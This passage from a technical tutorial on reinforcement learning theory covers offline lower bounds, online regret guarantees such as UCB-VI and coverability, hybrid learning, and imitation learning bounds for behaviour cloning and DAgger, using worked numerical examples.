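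Linear action values alone don't imply completeness. Suppose one action in some state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while another gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with value 0.5. Both actions have value 1, so a single feature equal to 1 for both represents their values correctly. But a linear function of that feature cannot represent their different immediate rewards, which regression on one-step targets may require.

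The learner gets around this by skipping states where the choice of action hardly matters under any policy. Its regression target adds up the recorded rewards through the skipped states and uses a value estimate only at the next state it doesn't skip. This requires data that records what came next in the same episode, which separate transitions don't. If the learner skips only states where the actions differ in value by at most $\alpha$, the loss from skipping is at most $H\alpha$. Because these states aren't known in advance, the learner searches over a family of skipping rules.

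Tkachuk and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to carry out the search for a near-optimal policy. The number of episodes is also large, since the formula gives 80 billion, before constants and logarithms, for $C_0=2$, $H=10$, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The lower bounds for trajectory data assume realizability only for the policy under evaluation or for the optimal one, so they do not contradict this result. *A Tutorial* lists as unstudied an intermediate case in which the class contains every policy's values but the data, collected by running a policy, cover only one comparator. Its author suspects that learning is possible in this case.

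### Applying a lower bound to one dataset

These lower bounds show that every algorithm fails in at least one environment that meets the assumptions. Those assumptions alone therefore cannot guarantee success, and even a user who knew that $C^\star=2$ and that the class was complete would need to know more. The bounds do not imply that an algorithm will fail on a particular dataset. In the example by Liu and colleagues, a learner cannot tell a middle state's group from the state itself. In real problems, however, states that look alike often behave alike, and a learner can use this.

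The number of states $S$ also matters. For a million states, ignoring constants, $S^{1/3}$ is 100 and $\sqrt S$ is 1,000, and most datasets are larger than either. Images and text have so many possible states that, by the same formulas, no feasible dataset is large enough to learn from without some other assumption.

Sometimes the data resolve the difficulty. With 100 records per step and a million states in each group, about one dataset in 200 contains a matching middle state, and the learner can tell when it does. But no amount of data from the same source can settle the choice between $x$ and $y$, and testing on held-out records doesn't help either. All four candidate functions have a Bellman residual of at most 0.001 on such records, yet acting greedily on one of them leads to $s_A$ and then to the action with reward $-2$. The expected return is then $-1.5$, while the optimum is about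 $1.5$.

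## Online reinforcement learning: guarantees over all environments

An online learner could settle the choice between $x$ and $y$ in the last example by trying both, though it would sometimes receive a reward of $-2$. Because it can collect missing records itself, its guarantees need no coverage assumption. The best-known guarantees hold for every environment with a given number of states, actions and steps. Some episodes go poorly while the learner gathers information, and regret is the total expected reward it loses over all episodes compared with an optimal policy.

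### Regret and the policy one keeps

If the learner plays the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ in $K$ episodes, its regret against the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_k)\big).$$

Each term compares expected returns, so luck within an episode does not affect it. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

A user usually wants a single policy rather than the whole sequence the learner played. Chen and colleagues draw one uniformly at random from that sequence. Its expected loss is exactly $\text{Regret}(K)/K$, and by Markov's inequality its loss is at most $\text{Regret}(K)/(\delta K)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the average loss is 0.22, the drawn policy loses more than 2.2 with probability at most 10%. For 99% confidence the bound is 22, which is useless if the total reward in an episode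 is at most 10.

Drawing several policies at random makes it more likely that at least one is good. Each has at most a 50% chance of losing more than twice the average, so the chance that ten independent draws all do is below 1 in 1,000. Test episodes can then identify a good one. The last policy played has no such guarantee, because the learner may still be trying an unfamiliar action in the final episode.

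### Adding the uncertainty instead of subtracting it

Offline, the pessimistic learner picks the slot machine with the highest $\bar r_a - b_a$, the observed average minus its uncertainty. Online, the standard rule is to pick the highest $\bar r_a + b_a$, an idea that Chen and colleagues trace to Lai and Robbins in 1985. If every true average lies within $b_a$ of the observed one, then for the chosen machine $\hat a$ and any comparator $c$,

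$$r_c \le \bar r_c + b_c \le \bar r_{\hat a} + b_{\hat a} \le r_{\hat a} + 2b_{\hat a}.$$

The loss is at most twice the uncertainty about the machine the learner plays, whereas the pessimistic learner's loss was at most twice the uncertainty about the comparator. With a fixed dataset, the new bound would be worse, because $b_{\hat a}$ could stay large forever. But an online learner gets a new record of $\hat a$ each time it plays that machine, so it cannot overrate the machine for long.

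Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the rule to many decisions with upper confidence bound value iteration (UCB-VI). Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step with

$$f_h(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big\{r(s,a)+\widehat{\mathbb E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\big]+b_h(s,a),\ H\Big\}.$$

It then plays the greedy policy for $f$ and adds the new records to its counts. An action with no records has the value $H$, the largest possible return. Apart from this cap, the update is the same as in pessimistic value iteration, but with the sign of $b$ reversed.

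With no records of the pot plant, the learner initially values every action at 3. It eventually waters moist soil and observes that the soil becomes waterlogged. It still doesn't prefer to leave moist soil alone, because its values for waterlogged soil are too high and raise its estimate for watering. That preference changes only after it has observed over some episodes that waterlogged soil never recovers.

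Random experimentation would also discover this, but it can be very slow in longer problems. If a reward comes only after twenty correct choices in a row between two actions, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. Azar and colleagues warn that such undirected exploration can take exponentially long, and they rely on optimism because it sends the learner towards states and actions it knows little about.

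### Why the learner needs no coverage assumption

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) bases its analysis of UCB-VI on two facts. The value estimates are optimistic, and their Bellman residuals are small. If $b$ is at least as large as the error in the estimated average over next states, then $f$ is nowhere below the optimal action values, and its residual $e$ is at most $2b$. The identity for residuals along a policy's own path then gives

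$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_k) \le \mathbb E[f_1(s_1,\pi_k)]-J(\pi_k) = H\,\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_k}}[e] \le 2H\,\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_k}}[b].$$

This bound averages $b$ over the states visited by $\pi_k$, the policy the learner is about to run, whereas the corresponding bound for pessimism averaged $b$ over the comparator's states, which the data might not contain.

To bound the total, take the simple choice $b = H/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of earlier visits to that state and action at that step. (Before the first visit, we can set $N$ to 1.) The first $n$ visits then contribute at most about

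$$H\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt2}+\dots+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big) \le 2H\sqrt n.$$

The learner makes $KH$ visits across $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The sum of the bonuses is largest when each combination gets $K/(SA)$ visits, and it then equals $2H^2\sqrt{SAK}$. The calculation involves no density ratio. A combination that the learner never visits adds nothing to the sum, and one that it visits often has a small bonus.

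A bonus based on the estimated variance of the next state's value saves a further factor of $\sqrt H$. Each of these variances can be as large as $H^2$, which would suggest a total of $H^3$ for an episode. Their expected sum, however, equals the variance of the episode's total reward and therefore never exceeds $H^2$. With this refinement, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}.$$

Chen and colleagues' proof of this rate for UCB-VI holds only once there are at least about $S^3AH^3$ episodes. The difficulty, as in offline RL, is that the estimated probabilities and the values come from the same data. The proof avoids this by comparing the estimated values with the fixed optimal ones, which gives a loose bound until the two are close.

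A variant called Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP) re-estimates the transition probabilities for a combination only when its number of visits reaches a power of two. This leaves few enough possible update schedules for a proof to cover all of them at once, and the rate holds from the first episode. It is unknown whether UCB-VI needs the long start or whether a better proof would remove that requirement. MVP also changes its policy less often, which matters when each change takes a lot of time or money. With 500 combinations and a million episodes, it makes at most 10,000 changes.

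### The best possible rate

No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. Chen and colleagues prove this with environments that behave like a pump. A working pump gives a reward of 1 per step, and a broken one gives nothing for the rest of the episode. Every action breaks the pump with probability about $1/H$, but at each step this probability is $\varepsilon/H^2$ lower for one unknown action.

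A wrong action reduces the expected total reward by about $\varepsilon/H$, because a breakage forfeits up to $H$ later rewards, so always choosing wrongly loses about $\varepsilon$ per episode. Detecting the better action takes on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trials of each action. A learner with $K = AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes therefore loses about $\varepsilon$ in most of them, for a total of $\varepsilon K=\sqrt{AH^3K}$. If each episode begins with one of $S/2$ unrelated pumps, the learner must solve $S/2$ such problems with a fraction of the episodes for each, which gives the factor $\sqrt S$.

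*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the lower bound as $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, which is the same rate written in terms of the number of steps, $T=KH$, instead of the number of episodes, $K$. Azar and colleagues' rate of $\sqrt{HSAT}$ is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt H$ because they assume that transition probabilities do not change from step to step, which lets the learner pool data from all steps.

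The table below gives the rate for 10 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 10, with rewards of at most 1 per step, omitting constants and logarithms. A complete failure is an episode with a policy that earns 0 when the optimal policy earns 10.

| Episodes | Total regret | Regret per episode | Equivalent number of complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,000 | 10 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 2.2 | 2,200 |
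| 1,000,000 | 224,000 | 0.22 | 22,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,240,000 | 0.022 | 224,000 |

Under this rate, the learner could fail in every one of the first 500 episodes. After a million episodes, the average loss is 2% of the possible return, which still allows about 22,000 complete failures. These might all come early, or each policy might fail in about 2% of its episodes. With more training, the average loss falls, but the number of failures allowed keeps rising.

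This rate is not proven for UCB-VI at a million episodes, because the proof requires about $S^3AH^3$ episodes, which is five million here. It is proven for MVP, but only up to the omitted factors, which can be large enough to make a bound uninformative. Azar and colleagues give every constant in their bound for UCB-VI. With $\delta=0.05$ and a million episodes, its leading term alone is about 57 million, although no learner can lose more than 10 million. The complete bound first falls below the maximum possible loss at about 18 billion episodes. Such constants reflect how the proof combines its inequalities and do not predict how the algorithm will perform. The rate is more useful for comparing problems. For example, it implies that halving the average loss takes four times as many episodes, and that doubling the horizon takes eight times as many for the same average loss.

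Finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal takes on the order of $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ recorded steps. Chen and colleagues point out that a learner with a simulator it can query at any state needs just as many in the worst case, so having to reach states by acting adds surprisingly little to the number of steps needed.

### Easy environments

Minimax regret reflects only the hardest case, which in the worked example is a pump with one action whose risk is about 9.8% and others whose risk is 10%. Ignoring constant factors, telling two such actions apart takes on the order of 18,000 trials. If the better action's risk were 5%, it would take about 36.

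The gap-based bound for slot machines from the first section is instance-dependent, meaning that it depends on the environment at hand. Suppose a machine pays $\Delta$ less on average than the best one. Once the learner has pulled it more than $8\log(T^2/\delta)/\Delta^2$ times in a run of $T$ pulls, its optimistic estimate falls below the best machine's with high probability, and the learner stops pulling it. Each pull loses $\Delta$ on average, so the total loss is about $8\log(T^2/\delta)/\Delta$. The loss also can't exceed $T\Delta$, since the learner has only $T$ pulls. For a million pulls and $\delta=0.01$, these two limits are equal at a gap of about 0.016. The learner loses less when the gap is much larger, because it detects the gap quickly, or much smaller, because even pulling the machine every time loses little.

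In full decision processes, the difficulty also depends on how often a policy can reach the state where the actions differ. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* cites Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), who measure difficulty by "gap-visitation complexity" and prove bounds for individual environments. Their bounds contain smaller terms that grow with the number of states.

### Exploring without a reward

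A learner with low regret learns little about bad choices. If one of two slot machines pays 0.5 less than the other, the learner pulls it only about 1,000 times in a million. Similarly, a learner growing a plant stops using waterlogged soil once it has enough data to avoid it. If someone later replaces the plant with one that thrives in a bog, the learner's records may be of little use.

Reward-free exploration, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this. The learner explores before anyone specifies the rewards, and its data must be good enough to find a near-optimal policy for any rewards that someone chooses later. One way to do this is to use the uncertainty $b$ as the reward, so that the learner visits the places it knows least about. For a policy $\pi$ and any reward function, the return in the estimated environment differs from the true one by at most

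$$H\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[b].$$

When no policy can collect more than $\varepsilon$ of this artificial reward in an episode, the learner can predict every policy's return to within $\varepsilon$. The best policy in the estimated environment is then within $2\varepsilon$ of optimal in the real one.

This guarantee holds for all policies at once and requires no assumption about a given dataset. It requires more data because $b$ must bound the error for every possible value function instead of a single one. Azar and colleagues note that the transition probabilities for one state and action form an $S$-dimensional vector, while the value of that state and action is one number. Bounding all these errors through the transition probabilities multiplies the number of records needed by up to $S$.

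The guarantee still does not cover every state equally. If no policy reaches some state in more than one in 10,000 episodes, knowing nothing about it changes the expected return of a ten-step episode by at most 0.001, so the learner has no reason to investigate it further.

### A good dataset that nobody has

All the online bounds so far grow with the number of states, which again makes them useless for camera images. A quantity from offline theory can take the place of this number. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* defines the coverability coefficient as the best all-policy concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve:

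$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\max_{\pi} C^\pi.$$

It is a property of the environment, not of a dataset. The paper proves that it also equals the largest value, over all steps, of a sum across state-action pairs, where each term is the highest probability with which any policy can reach that pair at that step.

In the plant example, the first morning has one state and two actions, and for each action some policy takes it with certainty, so the sum is 2. On the third morning, a policy can make the soil dry with probability 3/4, moist with probability 3/4 or waterlogged with certainty. With two actions in each state, the sum is $2\times(3/4+3/4+1)=5$. The sum for the second morning is 4, so $C_{\text{cov}}$, the largest of the three sums, is 5. The notebook of the neighbour who tossed a coin had a coefficient of 8, and no notebook could have a coefficient below 5.

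If the learner sees only photographs of the soil, no two alike, the number of states becomes very large, but the coefficient stays at 5 or below. The probability of reaching each kind of soil is split among the photographs that show it, and these shares add up to the same total. Passing traffic in the background doesn't raise the coefficient either. This is harder to prove, because a policy could base its actions on the traffic and so make the soil correlate with it.

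The learner does not know which $\mu$ achieves the minimum, and it doesn't have to find out. An existing algorithm, GOLF, keeps all value functions whose squared Bellman error on the data so far is close to the smallest achievable, picks the one that promises the highest return and plays its greedy policy. If the function class $\mathcal F$ satisfies Bellman completeness and the total reward of an episode is at most 1, its regret is at most of order

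$$H\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\,K\log|\mathcal F|},$$

up to logarithmic factors in $K$, $H$ and $1/\delta$. The number of states does not appear.

The ideal distribution, $\mu^\star$, appears only in the proof. The proof treats a state–action pair as new at a given step until the expected number of visits from past policies reaches $C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu^\star(s,a)$. No single policy can visit the pair with a higher probability than this, so the expected visits while it is new total at most $2C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu^\star(s,a)$. Summing over all pairs gives at most $2C_{\text{cov}}$ per step for the entire run, regardless of the number of pairs. Once a pair is no longer new, past data cover it well enough that a small squared residual on those data limits the residual under the next policy. The residuals must be squared because positive and negative errors could cancel in an average. The paper leaves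 open whether realizability would be enough without completeness.

Weaker coverage conditions that are enough for offline learning are not enough for online learning. In every environment, the optimal policy's own occupancy distribution has $C^\star=1$, so knowing that such a distribution exists does not help the learner. The paper also considers coverage that counts only the errors a function class can make. A dataset with this property suffices for offline learning under completeness, but in some two-action environments where such a dataset exists, an online learner without it needs exponentially many episodes. This separation favours the learner with the dataset, whereas the one in the previous section favoured the online learner. The construction relies on a definition that averages coverage over the steps of an episode, and a stricter definition might avoid the problem.

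### Starting from logged data

Hybrid reinforcement learning combines a fixed dataset with interaction. The simplest version starts an optimistic algorithm's visit counts at the number of logged records. In the worked example, a million episodes give each of the 500 combinations an average of 20,000 visits. Starting with 20,000 logged records of each combination makes the sum of the simple bonuses $H/\sqrt N$ about 59% smaller, and starting with 180,000 makes it 84% smaller.

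The gain depends on what the log contains. With the notebook of the neighbour who never watered, the learner wouldn't need to find out how unwatered soil behaves. It would still have to water a few plants itself, but an optimistic learner would do this anyway, because actions missing from the log have the highest bonuses. The log therefore doesn't need to cover a good policy, unlike in offline RL.

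Logged data can also mislead if they come from a different environment, for example another variety of plant. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, study this case for environments whose transition probabilities are an unknown weighted combination of known models. Their algorithm provably improves on purely online learning if the logged data have good coverage or the two environments are similar. Otherwise it ignores the logged data and does as well as a purely online learner. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds.

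Some hybrid bounds require a great deal of data before they become useful. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a regret bound that shrinks as the number $n$ of expert demonstrations grows. The regret bound includes the probability that the learner ever meets a state–action pair the demonstrations cover poorly, and the paper bounds this probability by a term of order $KH\sqrt{S^2A\log(n)/n}$ for $K$ online episodes. In the worked example, ignoring constants, this term falls below 1 only at about $2\times10^{18}$ demonstrations.

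*Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) describes how, in practice, fine-tuning a policy learned from offline data with a value-based algorithm can make it much worse, because no equally good value function is available at the start. Pessimism in the offline algorithm can also hinder later exploration. JSRL avoids fine-tuning by running the offline policy for the first part of each episode, then switching to a new policy that learns from the states the offline policy reached. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that language model developers also combine offline and online data, typically by adding a separately weighted supervised term to the reinforcement learning objective.

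### Starting states, resets and costs

A regret bound for all environments holds whichever environment the learner trains in, but it does not apply if that environment later changes. Suppose one training episode in 1,000 starts in an unusual state, from which the learned policy earns 0 when it could have earned 10. That adds 0.01 to the average loss, well within the 0.22 from the worked example. If every episode after training starts in that state, the same policy loses 10 per episode. As in offline RL, the bound does not carry over to a different starting distribution, and a change in the transition probabilities can increase the loss just as much.

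The bound also relies on a reset after every episode. The loss from waterlogging a plant is limited to the rest of that three-morning episode, because a new plant then replaces it. A learner with only one plant would have no such limit.

The bound also doesn't restrict what the learner tries. An optimistic learner deliberately takes actions with unknown consequences, and any harm they cause enters the theory only through the reward. If one outcome is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary lost reward, the rewards must include a loss of that size, and rescaling them to fit the theorem multiplies the regret bound by 1,000. In the worked example, the bound would rise from 0.22 to about 220 per episode, and returning it to 0.22 would take a million times as many episodes.

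## Imitation learning: errors on the expert's states and on the learner's states

Guarantees for imitation learning use how often the learner disagrees with the expert to bound how much return the learner loses. The bound depends on whether we count disagreements on states the expert visits or on states the learner visits.

### When one mistake costs the rest of the episode

Suppose a policy trained by behaviour cloning disagrees with a deterministic expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps in the expert's own episodes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. To compare the two policies, start them in the same state with the same luck. They stay together until their first disagreement. The probability that an episode contains one is at most $H\varepsilon$, and the loss is then at most $H$, so

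$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le H^2\varepsilon.$$

Summing the performance difference lemma over the expert's states gives the same result. The bound comes from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Foster and colleagues write it as $RH\varepsilon$ when the total reward of an episode is at most $R$. For a task that either succeeds or fails, $R=1$ and the bound is $H\varepsilon$.

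Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the square with a learner that gets completely lost after one mistake. Every right action earns 1, and after the first wrong action there is no more reward. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, its first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $H-t+1$. The expected loss is

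$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} = H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is about 4.9, and the bound is 10. The table shows other horizons for the same $\varepsilon$. The last column is for the case where a mistake loses only the reward for that step.

| Horizon | Loss if a mistake forfeits all later reward | Bound $H^2\varepsilon$ | Loss if a mistake costs one step's reward |
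|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1,000 | 1 |

The loss in the example is about half the bound because a first mistake comes, on average, about halfway through the episode. But suppose that, on the expert's states, the learner errs at the first step in 10% of episodes and never at later steps. Its error rate over 100 steps is still 0.001, but it loses exactly 10 on average, which equals the bound, so no one can improve the bound without knowing more than $\varepsilon$.

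A mistake can cause many further errors even if it isn't permanent. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a result by Kääriäinen on predicting sequences. Suppose a program should write the same binary digit 100 times, copying each digit from the one before, and it miscopies one time in 1,000. After one copying error, every digit is wrong until a second error switches back to the right digit. Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong digits. If someone corrected each digit before the program copied it, the average would be only 0.1.

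The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ is worst-case over environments, reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and the timing of mistakes within the episode, but $\varepsilon$ is an average over the expert's states. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes the expert's states as the training distribution and the learner's states as the test distribution. The mismatch between them is called covariate shift. The bound assumes nothing about the learner's behaviour after it leaves the expert's path, so the proof counts all remaining reward as lost.

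### Labels for the states the learner reaches

One remedy is to train the policy on the distribution of states it will visit. Ross and Bagnell's forward training does this one step at a time. It trains a policy for the first step, runs it to collect second-step states, has the expert label those states, trains a separate second-step policy on them, and so on. A horizon of 1,000 requires 1,000 policies, and the method produces no usable result until the last one is trained.

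DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains a single policy for all steps. In its simplest form, the algorithm by Ross and colleagues works as follows:

1. Record some of the expert's episodes and train a policy on them.
2. Run that policy. At every state it reaches, the expert records the action they would have taken.
3. Add these states and labels to all the earlier data.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

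After a fixed number of rounds, the user keeps the policy that does best on validation data. In a variant, the expert takes some of the actions in the early rounds, because a poor first policy may spend most of its time in states a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track the kart can fall off. A person supplied the steering labels, and the learner was a linear controller that took a small image of the game as input. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more training laps, because the laps were nearly alike and did not show how to recover from the learner's mistakes. After 15 rounds with about 1,000 new labels each, DAgger produced a policy under which the kart never fell off.

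In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert labeled those states, and the policies eventually learned to get free. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task in which the program used its guess for one letter to help predict the next, where DAgger raised the share of correct letters from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on the program's earlier guesses, so covariate shift could cause fewer errors.

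### From regret to return

The distribution of DAgger's data changes each time the policy does, so the usual inequalities for independent samples don't apply. Ross and colleagues instead use a theory that allows the data to change arbitrarily.

In round $i$ the learner runs $\pi_i$. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the fraction of steps on which a policy $\pi$ would disagree with the expert on the states that $\pi_i$ reaches. The learner has to choose $\pi_i$ before it sees $\ell_i$. A no-regret algorithm guarantees, for any sequence of such losses,

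$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i)\ \le\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N,$$

where $\gamma_N$ tends to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows. (Regret here measures disagreements with the expert, whereas in the previous section it measured lost return.) On the left, $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the error of $\pi_i$ on the states that $\pi_i$ itself reaches. If $\varepsilon_N$ stands for the minimum on the right, the policies have an average error of at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on their own states, so at least one of them is that good.

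The halving algorithm from the first section shows why the changing data are not a problem. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, including the expert's, and the learner follows the majority of the surviving candidates throughout each episode. It then disagrees with the expert in at most nine training episodes, whatever states it reaches. DAgger is a no-regret algorithm because it retrains on all past data, provided the loss function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

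The last step is to convert errors on the learner's states into lost return. The performance difference lemma, summed over those states, weights each mistake by what it costs if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The largest such cost is the recoverability,

$$u=\max_{h,s,a}\big[V_h^{\pi_E}(s)-Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big].$$

An episode of length $H$ contains $H$ times the error rate in mistakes, so the best policy in the sequence satisfies

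$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le uH(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N).$$

With $u=1$, $H=100$, $\varepsilon_N=0.001$ and negligible $\gamma_N$, the loss is at most 0.1. The bound for cloning with the same error rate on the expert's states was 10.

### Recoverable and unrecoverable plants

For the pot plant and the expert policy "water only when dry", $u$ is 1.25, the return lost by watering the moist soil on the first morning. Over 100 mornings instead of three, the expert's return is about 66.9, and the same mistake reduces the return by 65.9 because waterlogged soil never recovers.

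Now suppose waterlogged soil becomes moist by the next morning if left alone and stays waterlogged if watered. A wrong action then loses at most 1 if the expert takes over afterwards, however long the episode, so $u=1$. The expert's recordings contain no waterlogged soil, so they don't show a clone what to do with it. Suppose the clone always waters waterlogged soil and mistakenly waters moist soil 0.15% of the time. Its error rate on the expert's states is then about 0.001, but after one such mistake the soil stays waterlogged for the rest of the episode. Over 100 mornings the clone loses about 3.2 on average. In DAgger the expert labels the waterlogged mornings "leave it alone", and a policy with an error rate of 0.001 on its own states loses at most 0.1 over the same 100 mornings.

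Expert labels are of little use after an irreversible mistake. In the example where one wrong action loses all later reward, even the expert can't recover any of it, so $u=100$ and DAgger's bound is $100\times100\times0.001=10$, the same as for cloning.

Ross and colleagues expect $u$ to stay small when the expert can get back to its usual states within a few steps. If the aim is only to agree with the expert, $u$ is at most 1. For other aims, $u$ depends on the reward function, which the learner doesn't see, so it can't be determined from the data alone. The regret inequality holds for every sequence of losses, which is more than DAgger needs in a fixed environment. The bound on return holds for every environment and reward function with the stated $u$. Its error term is an average over the states that the training policies reached.

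### What the error term contains

The two values of 0.001 in the comparison above measure different errors. In the bound for cloning, $\varepsilon$ is the learned policy's error on the expert's states. In DAgger's bound, $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single policy in the class achieves on all the states collected during training. This can be larger than $\varepsilon$, since a linear controller, for example, might imitate a driver well in the middle of the track and badly near the edge. If $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\varepsilon_N=0.02$, cloning's bound is 10, while DAgger's is 2 with $u=1$ and 20 with $u=10$. DAgger has the better bound only when $u\,\varepsilon_N$ is smaller than $H\varepsilon$, again ignoring $\gamma_N$.

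Nobody knows $\varepsilon_N$ in advance, because it depends on the policies that training produces. Ross and colleagues can replace it with a fixed number $\varepsilon$ by assuming that, for any distribution of states, some policy in the class has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and the learner consisted of four linear classifiers that used only image features. There is no reason to think such a learner could match the expert everywhere.

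The loss function can also inflate the error term. Disagreement with the expert is not convex, so the theorem uses a convex loss that is never smaller than it. Suppose a classifier should output 1 or −1, and the loss is the squared distance from the correct output. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 or −0.5 with the correct sign copies the expert perfectly, but its loss is 0.25. With $H=100$ and $u=1$, the bound on its lost return is 25.

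The number of episodes matters as well. Ross and colleagues' general bound for finite data adds $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$ to the error rate, where $n$ is the total number of episodes and the loss per step is at most 1. With $H=100$, $u=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this term alone still contributes 1 to the bound on lost return after 60,000 episodes, ten times as much as an error of 0.001. They suggest that a more refined analysis would need far fewer. If the class contains the expert's policy and that policy is deterministic, Foster and colleagues give DAgger a bound of order

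$$uH\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

With 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 episodes, this bound is 0.69 for $u=1$ and 69 for $u=100$, ignoring constants. The corresponding bound for behaviour cloning is also 69.

As in online reinforcement learning, the guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence or one drawn at random from it, not the last one trained. If a hundred policies have an average error of 0.001, the last could err on 10% of its steps while the other 99 make no errors. Finding the best policy requires more episodes labeled by the expert, because there are no rewards to compare.

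All these results assume that the environment resets after each episode. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, compare this to giving a driving program a new car after every crash.

### What no algorithm can avoid

So far, $\varepsilon$ has been a given number. When there are finitely many states, we can work out how small it gets with $N$ recorded expert episodes. A clone can copy the expert at every state and step in the recordings, so it errs only where a state is missing. A state that the expert visits with probability $p$ at some step is missing from the recordings of that step with probability $(1-p)^N$. It therefore adds at most $p(1-p)^N$ to the error at that step, which is never more than about $0.37/N$, whatever $p$ is. With $S$ states, the error rate is of order $S/N$ and the loss of order

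$$\frac{SH^2}{N}.$$

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Ross and Bagnell's earlier example describes a particular policy with error $\varepsilon$ and a loss of order $H^2\varepsilon$, but it does not establish this lower bound, because a learner that clones the expert in that example from even one recorded episode loses nothing.

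The new construction has one common state, many rare ones and a bad one. At each step, the right action earns 1 and leads to a state drawn at random from the common and rare states, where each rare state has probability $1/(N+1)$. Any other action earns nothing and leads to the bad state, where the learner stays without reward until the end. The right action is chosen at random for every state and step, so recordings of one state contain no information about the right action in another.

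With 100 states, two actions, a horizon of 100 and 10,000 expert episodes, each rare state is missing from the recordings of a given step with probability 37%. The learner meets an unfamiliar state on about 0.36% of steps and guesses wrong half the time, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0018. By the formula for the one-mistake example, the learner loses about 8.6 on average. No algorithm has a lower average loss over all the possible experts, so every algorithm loses at least that much when imitating at least one of them. Rajaraman and colleagues' upper bound for cloning, including its constant, is 44. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) restates the lower bound as a number of expert episodes. With these values of $S$ and $H$, keeping the loss below 1 takes on the order of a million episodes in the worst case.

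This is a worst case over environments and experts, and the hardest environment changes with $N$. If the rare states keep their probability of 1/10,001 and the number of recordings rises to 100,000, almost none are missing from the recordings, and the loss falls from 8.6 to about 0.001. The bound falls only tenfold, because it then applies to an environment with even rarer states. The construction also relies on the right action in a state depending on the step. If the right action were the same at every step, the learner could use all of the roughly 100 appearances of each rare state in the original million recorded steps, and would hardly ever have to guess.

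Knowing the transition probabilities helps. The learner can then work out which actions lead back to familiar states. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm copies the expert wherever it has a recording. Elsewhere it chooses actions that make its visits resemble those in a held-out half of the data. Its loss is at most of order

$$\min\Big\{H\sqrt{\frac SN},\ \frac{SH^{3/2}}{N}\Big\}.$$

Ignoring constants, this is 10 in the example, compared with 100 for $SH^2/N$. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, extend the idea to larger problems with a simulator. They call this "online" imitation learning, although the learner never queries the expert.

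The lower bound of order $SH^2/N$ also applies to DAgger, because querying the expert doesn't help in the hard construction. A learner that departs from the expert's action lands in the bad state and learns nothing more in that episode. It learns the most by following the expert's advice at every step, which produces the same data as $N$ recorded episodes.

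## When interaction with the expert improves the guarantee

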